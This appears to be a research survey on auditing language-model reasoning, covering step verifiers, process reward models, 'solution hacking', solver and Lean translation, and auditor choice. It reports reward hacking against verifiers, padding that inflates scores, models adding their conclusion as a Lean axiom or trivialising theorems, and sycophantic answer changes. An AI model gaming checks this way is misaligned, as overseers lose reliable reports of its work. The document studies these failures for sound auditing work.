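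Cheaper models come fairly close to the best ones when an auditor needs only a verdict on the whole proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared six models on proofs that people had already graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some cases, the prompt mattered more than the model. A prompt for strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

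The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which Naik and colleagues say happened in two ways. Sometimes the verifier repeated the faulty reasoning word for word and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof. The researchers made use of this tendency to fill gaps with a prompt that tells the verifier to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. They then combined twelve calls, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the calls accepted it. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%.

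### What happens when the verifier knows the answer

Many tests of step verifiers supply the correct answer, which an auditor of a live decision would not normally have. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much difference having the correct answer makes. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with numbered steps. Physicists and language models labelled the solutions separately, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step.

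Eight critics reviewed the solutions. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when the prompt included an answer described as known to be correct. The improvement came from the solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. There was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step.

The researchers then kept the solutions the same but gave seven of the critics wrong answers presented as correct. When the supplied answer matched a faulty solution's conclusion, the share of faulty solutions the critics flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions they flagged was 58 points higher, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they identified a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error. The critics were largely comparing answers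 and then finding a step to fault. An auditor who gives a critic a presumed answer, such as last year's decision on a similar case, may therefore get a detailed objection to sound reasoning.

### Stress tests of process reward models

A verifier can do well on ordinary traces and still respond to features unrelated to validity. Tiwari and colleagues edited solutions and measured how the edits changed the scores given by two process reward models, Qwen and Skywork, each with 7 billion parameters. Rewording a solution or changing its length rightly made almost no difference. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20. A verifier whose score barely changes when the question is missing cannot be checking closely whether the steps answer it.

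Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions. They padded the solutions with restatements, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, and added phrases such as "clearly". Simple arithmetic explains why padding can work. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m restatements with an average score of s, the overall average changes by

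m / (k + m) × (s − r)

If four steps average 0.6, adding four restatements that average 0.9 raises the average to 0.75 without changing the argument. In Shihab and colleagues' experiment, padding raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering did the same to Math-Shepherd, an older model, in 32.8%. Confident wording had less effect, at most 13.9%. The researchers judged correctness by the final answer, so their results show that scores can move without good reason, but not how well the models recognise valid steps.

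The worst failures appear when a model trains against the verifier. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to earn high scores from a verifier on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. With a Skywork model as the verifier, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the solutions removed 43% of the gain, which suggests that much of it came from style. With Qwen as the verifier, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to output only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. A verifier that checks only for errors doesn't penalize that sentence, since it contains none.

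The model in training had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve hardly any of these problems at the start, so the low accuracy is less surprising than the high scores. The experiment shows why an auditor should ask whether the developer used the same verifier, or a similar one, to train the model under review. It does not show that verifiers overrate ordinary traces this badly.

Hand-written checks have the same weakness. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used access-control rules, where software can compute exactly which facts determined each decision to allow or block a request. One of their checks tested whether the facts a model cited were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Models trained against it learned to cite almost everything. A typical explanation listed eight facts when three were enough, and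 the check's score reached 0.94 while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A check that looked only at the decision could not tell good reasons from bad ones. Given two explanations of different quality, it scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Some solutions contain no faulty step and still fail to do what the problem asks. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this "solution hacking". A solution is a hack if it reaches the correct final answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem is meant to test, and gives no valid derivation of the answer. The shortcut may be a numerical search, a partial list of possibilities, a pattern guessed from a few cases, or a remembered answer. Using a different method from the official solution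 does not count as hacking, and neither does testing candidates when that is an accepted method and the solution rules out the alternatives.

In one chemistry example, a model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulphate, confirms that the figure fits, and stops. It never calculates the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so the solution does not rule them out. In another chemistry solution, the model also tries candidates, but it first derives an equation from the data and uses it to exclude the rivals. Ren and colleagues count this solution as clean.

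To find out how common hacks are, the researchers built a detector from three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Each model reads the problem and the solution without the reference answer, and the detector flags a solution if most of them judge it a hack. No model votes on its own solutions, so the other two must agree to flag one. The researchers applied the detector to 3,528 solutions from eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among each model's answers that would have received credit, the detector classed between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) as hacks, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

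The detector's own accuracy is modest. Experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions without knowing what an earlier version of the detector had decided. The published error counts cover 293 of them:

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say hacked | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Experts say clean | 32 | 158 | 190 |
| Total | 95 | 198 | 293 |

Recall is therefore 61.2%, the false-alarm rate is 17%, and about a third of the flags are wrong. Recall is 76% in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry. The detector and the experts agree on 75.4% of solutions, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

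Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed more hacks than it falsely flagged. But with these error rates, the detector would overcount hacks in any set where they made up fewer than about 30% of solutions. The error rates may not apply elsewhere, though, because the labelled sample deliberately contained many suspicious solutions. A correction that allows for this, using the earlier detector, raised the estimates in all three subjects. The true rates may well be higher than the published ones, but the evidence for any single model is weaker than "lower bound" suggests.

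Language models agreed with one another more than with the experts. On a sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude agreed with a kappa of 0.81. GPT-5.2 was much stricter, flagging 46% of solutions while the other two flagged about 26%. Two models can agree because both missed the same error. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The automated auditor accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

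An ordinary step verifier is a poor substitute for the detector. When the researchers tested one on solutions with correct answers, it passed 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions for minor errors.

The study audited written solutions, so its rates may not apply to raw traces. A model could find an answer by trial and error in its trace, then write a proper derivation in its solution. It could also leave the search out of the solution and present a guess as a known formula.

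### Does a flaw matter if the answer is right?

Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps in a long trace play no part in deriving the final answer. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct answer contained a false step. Someone who needs only the answer could reasonably say that such flaws are harmless and that rejecting those solutions would waste good work.

A model can even give the right answer when its trace never corrects an error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of small reasoning models working on school mathematics problems. In one case, the trace carried the mistake through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases for three models based on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers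 attribute it to the model detecting the error internally without showing this in the text. In unaltered traces, however, a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer occurred at most 1.9% of the time, and when the reasoning ended at the wrong result, the answer was nearly always wrong too.

One reason to care about flaws in the reasoning is that an auditor may not know the right answer, whereas in all of these studies someone already did. Such an auditor can't tell whether flawed reasoning happened to reach the right answer, and has to treat the answer as unsupported. Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the official answer to 16 was incorrect or physically impossible. And when the output is a proof or a legal analysis, the reasoning is part of what the user asked for.

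Flaws matter even more when deciding whether to trust the model on new cases. *PRIME* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for consistent reasoning as well as right answers raised its average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, and attributes the gain to less reward for lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues told models not to take shortcuts and let them decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost answers had come from shortcuts, which suggests that the models could not have derived them. But a user who could check the answers independently would have lost useful results under those instructions.

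These two purposes can lead to opposite verdicts on the same solution. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* counts as a hack one solution to a problem that asks which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. The model estimates the size of the primes, tests nearby numbers for primality, and multiplies groups of primes until one product matches. This may be cheating if the problem is meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is certain if the primality tests and the multiplication are correct. An auditor checking the argument should accept this solution but still reject the thallium solution, which does not rule out the alternatives.

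An auditor deciding whether to accept one answer can remove the faulty step and everything that relies on it, then check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the auditor can record the flaw and still accept the answer. If the argument needs a new idea to work again, the trace does not support the answer, even if the auditor can supply that idea.

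## How far can a trace be translated into logic and checked by a solver?

Unlike a step verifier, which estimates whether a step is sound, a logic solver can prove that a step follows from stated premises. In recent work, a language model usually translates the trace into the formal logic that the solver needs. One such method, VeriCoT, certified 45% of traces on artificial logic puzzles but only 15% on tax law. A certificate covers only the translated argument, so if the translation changes the meaning, the solver may prove a claim that isn't in the trace.

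### How VeriCoT tests a step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, translate each step of a trace into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. "Charlie lives with Bob" becomes LivesWith(charlie, bob), and there are symbols for "not", "and", "if" and "for all". The solver is Z3, a program that takes a set of formulas, including arithmetic ones, and works out whether they can all be true at once. Pei, Du and Jin, in *FoVer*, also combine a language model with Z3. VeriCoT handles each step as follows:

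1. A language model translates the step, reusing the terms it has already defined. If it needs a new term, it defines one and tries again, up to three times. If the translation still fails, the step gets the label "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests whether the step can be true together with everything established so far. If it cannot, the label is "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the opposite of the step can be true together with everything established so far. If it cannot, the step must follow, and VeriCoT accepts it.
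4. If the step neither follows nor contradicts anything, a language model looks for premises that would support it. These can come from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that conflict with earlier statements, and repeats the third test with the rest added. If the step still doesn't follow, the label is "ungrounded".
5. Optionally, an LLM judge reviews the premises. It checks whether those attributed to a document are really in it, and whether the common-sense ones are acceptable. Without this stage, a premise such as "the sky is purple" could support a step.

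VeriCoT certifies a trace only if every step passes. It also lists the premises a reader would have to believe to accept the argument.

### The benefits example

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple case. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. A source document gives the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

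| Step in the trace | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The source document |
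| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

The second step becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. It doesn't follow from the first step, which contains a birth year but no rule connecting birth years to ages. The added premise is:

for all x and y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Setting x to Charlie and y to 2023 gives an age of at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. This rules out the step's negation, an age above 18, so the step follows.

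The third step misquotes the document's age limit as 18 instead of 21. An auditor comparing the two texts might mark this as an error, but the solver accepts it because everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21, so the narrower rule follows from the real one.

Suppose the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15". Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise about ages, but this seems to be a mistake. The premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 15 is within it, so under the procedure above the step would be ungrounded. To prove it false, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as a rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17. An "ungrounded" step may therefore be false, and an auditor should not treat it as merely unproven.

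If the rule were missing from the source document, the third step would be ungrounded, unless the language model supplied the rule itself as common sense. If the trace ended with "Charlie does not qualify", the label would be "contradiction", because the earlier steps prove that he does.

### How many traces pass

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has puzzles built from short lists of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The pass rate is the share of traces that VeriCoT certified, precision is the share of certified traces with a correct answer, and task accuracy is the share of all traces with a correct answer. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

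| | Traces | Pass rate | Precision | Task accuracy | Accuracy of uncertified traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | about 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | about 79% |

On ProofWriter, certified answers were clearly more accurate than uncertified ones. On BioASQ, they were only about four percentage points more accurate, and with 86 certified traces that gap could easily be chance. The gap on SARA is larger but is based on only 56 certified traces. The method therefore worked best on puzzles whose sentences are already close to logical formulas. Rejecting every uncertified answer about tax law would discard 85% of the answers, and nearly four in five of the discarded answers would be correct.

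Precision also measures whether certified traces reach correct answers, not whether their arguments are sound. Like the "solution hacks" described earlier, a certified trace can reach the right answer through a bad argument if the translation hides the flaw.

Most uncertified traces failed because a step was ungrounded. In one ProofWriter trace, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but added that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. This was false, because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT had not added that fact to its list and so labelled the remark ungrounded. In a tax case, the untranslatable step was a comment that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which expresses a possibility rather than a definite claim. Neither remark affected the answer. An auditor of a long raw trace would probably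 have to remove such remarks before translating it.

The researchers also gave the model the errors and had it rewrite the failed traces. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but task accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each. The model seems to have mostly written better arguments for the answers it already had. That may help someone checking the argument, but a trace rewritten to satisfy a solver is weaker evidence of how the model first reached its answer.

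### Who accepts the premises?

Nearly every certificate depends on premises that a language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. The LLM judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises from documents as properly grounded, but on SARA it found only 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

Premises matter just as much when VeriCoT rejects a step. One BioASQ question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. The trace first described the pores as passing molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later as passing large therapeutic molecules. These statements conflict only if the therapeutic molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, a premise the language model had added as common sense. A biologist would need to confirm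 that premise before anyone relied on the rejection.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method proves only that the translated trace follows from the premises. It cannot guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation is correct. The list of premises is still useful to an auditor because a few short statements take less time to check than a whole argument.

### Asking for a trace that software can read

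An auditor can avoid some of the translation by having the model write its trace in a format that software can read. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. Each step looks like a line of Python, with a name from a fixed list, the inputs and the outputs. The steps are not working code, so the model generates the outputs itself and can get them wrong.

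The main test used medical scores, which a clinician works out from a patient's notes using either a set of rules or a formula. For a rule-based score, the model should list the rules in its trace, then for each rule find the measurement, convert its units, evaluate the rule and add the points to the total. If the first step lists five rules and the trace contains only four evaluation steps, the model has skipped one. A few lines of code can detect this without medical knowledge.

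| Audit | Traces that fail | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

Traces that skipped a rule were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. But the model was wrong on more than half of the rule-based questions, and these figures imply that the first audit flagged only about a fifth of its wrong answers. The audit checks that the trace contains an evaluation step for each rule, but not that the model evaluated the rule correctly or used the right measurement.

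Answers whose traces failed the arithmetic audit were as accurate as those whose traces passed. The audit required exact equality, while the test accepted any answer within a set tolerance, so harmless rounding may explain many of the failures. An auditor who sent every failed trace for review would have spent time on half of the formula questions and learned nothing about which answers were wrong.

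Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no handwritten rules. It measures only how typical the order of the step names is for the task. On the formula questions, the model answered 97% correctly when its trace was in the most typical third, and 72% when it was among the least typical. But when the researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use the same format on the rule-based questions, its answers were somewhat less accurate when its traces were more typical, though the difference could have been chance. This kind of audit can help decide which traces to review first, but it cannot identify the fault.

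The handwritten audits gave similar results for Claude, which had no special training in the format. An organisation could therefore try them on a model it did not build. But if that model already reasons in a hidden raw trace, the structured version is only a written solution.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and train models to reason by writing programs for Z3, reading the results and correcting the programs. Training raised the accuracy of their smallest model from 85.6% to 97.0% across 37 sets of problems. Z3 makes the deductions, so there is no need to trust the model to make them. But the model still has to translate the question into a program. Ganguly and colleagues warn that a program can run successfully without matching the question, so they assess the quality of the programs separately.

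### Full formal proof

Formal proof is the strictest version of this approach. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, the author writes both the theorem and the proof formally, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step is valid. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, so an auditor doesn't need to read the proof, even if an unreliable language model wrote it.

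The auditor does need to read the theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) The example has three plausible Lean versions:

- The correct version requires the set to contain at least one point, and states that some point has a value at least as high as every other.
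- Another version omits the requirement that the set is not empty. An empty set has no maximum, so this version is false.
- The last version amounts to the claim that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. This is true of any function, because each point can be compared with itself.

Lean would reject any proof of the false version, but it would accept a one-line proof of the trivial one. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed might think the model had proved the real theorem.

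A formal proof can also use a different argument from the one in the trace. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) treats a proof as faithful only if it reflects how the written argument reaches its conclusion. An auditor who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can accept any proof of it, but a proof that uses a different argument doesn't show whether the trace's own argument is valid.

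### How translations go wrong

Mathematicians can build on Lean libraries of agreed definitions. Most everyday questions have no such library, so the translator has to invent the terms. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied this situation in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* by giving 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had some premises and a conclusion. The models had to translate the problem into Lean and, if they could, prove the conclusion true or false.

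In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a further rule connecting medals won in a place with medals won at the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, although its trace included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the trivial proof, and the model correctly reported that the conclusion was true. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still gave "uncertain" as its final answer.

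Added axioms are easier to find than mistranslations. In this part of the experiment, the models translated the problem first and were then told to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, which software detected by comparing the files from the two stages. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, it had added the conclusion itself. This comparison cannot catch a mistranslation made at the first stage, because there is no earlier file to compare. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated a design "by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the LLM judge did not notice.

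Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the models translated and proved in one go. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. In the 124 cases where the proof led to a wrong answer, the judge considered the translation faithful in 95. The judge missed some mistranslations, so the number of unfaithful translations may be higher than the judge's count.

For an auditor, the most worrying translation errors are those that repair a faulty step. *FaithformBench* (2026) notes that a faithful translation has to keep an invalid step invalid. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that experts reviewing a system for checking students' proofs judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student multiplied two matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean could not process the faulty statement, so the language model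 corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. The same could happen to a model's trace, and the solver would then certify reasoning that the trace does not contain.

### Checking the translation

Checking a translation directly requires a correct translation to compare it with, and an auditor who had one would not need the check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes the problem as circular. The available methods can find errors but do not prove that none remain.

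One way to check a translation into logic is to translate it back. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this on rules about who may use which data. Software turns each formal rule back into English, and a language model checks whether the original sentence states that rule. Together with some simple automatic tests, this sent 10.5% of sentences to a person and caught 26 of 31 errors. These were single sentences from written policies, and a trace full of references to earlier steps would probably be harder.

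*AIProver* (2026) has a model go through the English theorem clause by clause and find the part of the Lean statement that matches each one. The model then checks the Lean statement for conditions that the English does not contain. A human reviewer could use the same procedure, but *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports that ambiguous wording leads both models and human annotators to misjudge translations.

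Software can also leave a case undecided. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a model's answers against a company's written policy. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the service marks anything below it as ambiguous instead of valid or invalid, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. An auditor can send those cases to a person.

### Translating a policy once

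When many decisions depend on the same rules, an expert can check the translation of the rules once and reuse it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) built a system of this kind for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They used OpenAI's o1 to translate the regulations, and then the reasons the agency gave in 50 disputed cases. Those reasons came from official notices, not traces, and some of the decisions may not have involved AI.

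In one case, the agency stopped a person's benefits because their income was above the limit for a one-person household. They had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, for a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found that the decision, the stated reason and the regulation were consistent. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

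Across all 50 cases, the system distinguished original decisions from reversed ones about 98% of the time. But a reversed decision is an unusually obvious fault, and the researchers did not test subtler ones, such as a wrong income figure or a missed exemption.

Consistency is also a weaker test than entailment, which VeriCoT uses. In the published example, the regulation becomes "if income is above the limit, the applicant is not eligible". Suppose the agency had stopped the benefits of someone with an income of $1,000, which is below the limit. The formula covers only incomes above the limit, so a solver given only the published formulas would find no contradiction. An entailment test would reject the decision, because the formulas do not imply that someone with that income is ineligible.

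## Which model should check another model's reasoning?

A second model is useful as an auditor only if it catches faults that the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often in these cases if they shared a developer or base architecture, and more accurate models also agreed more often. The most accurate models may therefore be the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. A model from another developer is a sensible default, but in one experiment most auditors chosen that way made the results worse. It is safer to test candidate auditors on traces from the model being audited.

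### Are models lenient towards their own work?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and those of other families. The researchers measured the benefit as:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

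Checking improved accuracy most when the auditor and the solver came from different model families, and least when a model checked its own work. The gain is the accuracy of the solutions the auditor accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by other models in their family. Even between families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

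This may be partly because reasoning models have already checked their work once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, so Qwen3 had fewer errors left to find when it checked again.

Knowing who wrote the trace seems to matter little. In Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them straight after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them as an outsider. Hiding the author's name would therefore probably not make a model less lenient toward its own answers. Barring models from voting on their own solutions, as the solution-hacking study did, probably wouldn't remove the leniency either, because a closely related model can still vote.

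### When the trace persuades the auditor

In the main experiment by Tu and colleagues, judges marked 500 answers to factual questions, first without the trace and then with it. Qwen3-8B had written the answers, and only 23.2% were right. The published error figures are shares of all answers; converted to the measures used earlier, two of the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Recall without trace | Recall with trace | False alarms without trace | False alarms with trace |
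|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

When shown the reasoning trace, the weaker judge accepted nearly every answer. The stronger judge caught more wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the right ones. Every judge accepted more answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, which the researchers attribute to how plausible and well organised its reasoning looked.

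They also added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of each trace. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the rest of the argument was unchanged. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so an auditor that can work through the steps first might be harder to sway.

A model that reasons before judging can still have this problem. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when the reasoning model o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, its reasoning tended to contain phrases like "a valid next step" instead of an actual check. It made this mistake more often on steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" than on steps with concrete mathematical expressions it could test.

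### Does an auditor from another family do better?

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested whether one model could correct another that had followed a misleading cue. They used nine models from six families and multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The four "cognitive biases" they studied are reactions to such cues, not social biases about groups of people:

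- Bandwagon: the prompt states that 87% of respondents chose a particular option.
- Authority: the prompt states that leading professors favour an option.
- Distraction: the prompt includes an irrelevant paragraph.
- Sycophancy: the user mentions personally favouring a wrong option.

In the main tests, Qwen2.5-72B answered first. The auditor then received the same question, including the cue, with Qwen's trace and answer, and gave the final answer. Its instructions did not mention bias. Each cell below shows the percentage of questions the model got right alone, followed by the percentage it got right as auditor. Each figure covers 200 questions.

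| Auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 → 88.7 | 78.0 → 82.8 | 93.5 → 94.0 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 → 41.5 | 50.5 → 58.5 | 93.5 → 79.0 | 62.5 → 69.0 |
| GLM-5 | 72.5 → 57.5 | 59.0 → 71.5 | 89.5 → 93.0 | 88.5 → 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5 → 72.5 | 75.5 → 62.0 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 81.5 → 82.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 → 40.0 | 82.0 → 50.0 | 97.0 → 80.5 | 88.0 → 71.5 |
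| Qwen2.5-72B, auditing Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 → 83.5 | 66.5 → 74.0 | 95.5 → 92.7 | 65.5 → 72.5 |

The first figures in the bottom row are also the results with no audit. Compared with that baseline, four of the five outside auditors lowered accuracy on bandwagon questions, and all five lowered it on distraction questions. GPT-4o helped with bandwagon and authority cues, and GLM-5 was the best auditor for sycophancy.

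A model's own resistance to a cue did not predict how well it corrected Qwen. When answering alone, Kimi scored highest on three of the four cues, but it was the worst auditor on two of those three. On bandwagon questions, Kimi would have scored 83.0% by copying all of Qwen's answers and 87.5% by ignoring them. As an auditor it scored 40.0%, so it must have replaced many of Qwen's right answers with wrong ones.

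The audit prompt may be part of the reason. In the published version, the auditing model has to choose the better of two responses by answering "A or B", but some of the questions had options up to at least H. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi still scored 80.5% on distraction questions.

The evidence on family does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the auditor has to be a different model. Wang and colleagues report no results for a model auditing its own trace. Their only same-family result changes the first model as well as the auditor, so it does not isolate the effect of family. They also measured how differently the models responded to five test prompts. Kimi's responses were the most unusual, while GPT-4o, the best auditor on three cues, was about as similar to Qwen as models in the same family are to each other.

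Choosing the auditor by trial worked better. The researchers used half the questions to pick an auditor for each cue, giving most weight to how well it had corrected Qwen, and tested the choices on the other half. Accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no audit. When they left out the trial results and chose by difference and resistance alone, they ended up with Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 66.0%.

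This selection method assumes someone knows which kind of cue is in the question. Nearly all of its advantage over GPT-4o came from giving sycophancy questions to GLM-5, which did almost as well answering them alone. In such a case, an organisation might do better to replace the first model than to audit it.

### Auditing without the correct answer

Critics often compare a solution with a supplied answer and then find a step to fault, as the physics study showed. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, withhold the answer. Their auditor judges only whether the steps support the conclusion. An evaluating model scores the trace from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria:

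- Logical validity: the conclusion follows from the steps.
- Evidential support: every claim rests on evidence.
- Alternatives: the trace considers competing explanations.
- Causal alignment: the evidence is of the kind the question needs. A correlation between coffee and heart disease, for example, does not show what would happen if people stopped drinking coffee.

These combine into a "reasonableness" score, also from 0 to 1. The system compares the score with a target, 0.8 in the experiments, and uses the shortfall to decide how hard to press the model to revise. Chang and Geng tested the system on school mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint, and on causal questions with a built-in trap. They describe four failure mechanisms.

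In "latent competence suppression", a model works out the right answer but then gives a wrong one. For example, Llama 3.3 70B calculated that 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 to match the user's hint. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model returned to 45. Its accuracy over 500 problems was 96.2% without hints, 90.2% with them and 96.6% after the audit. The unaudited model had only one attempt at each problem, so some of the recovery may come from having a second try.

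The "false competence trap" is a fault in the judge. According to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers under criticism. GPT-5.2 judged the same responses and put the figure at 33.3%, which changed the measured overall effect of the criticism from helpful to harmful.

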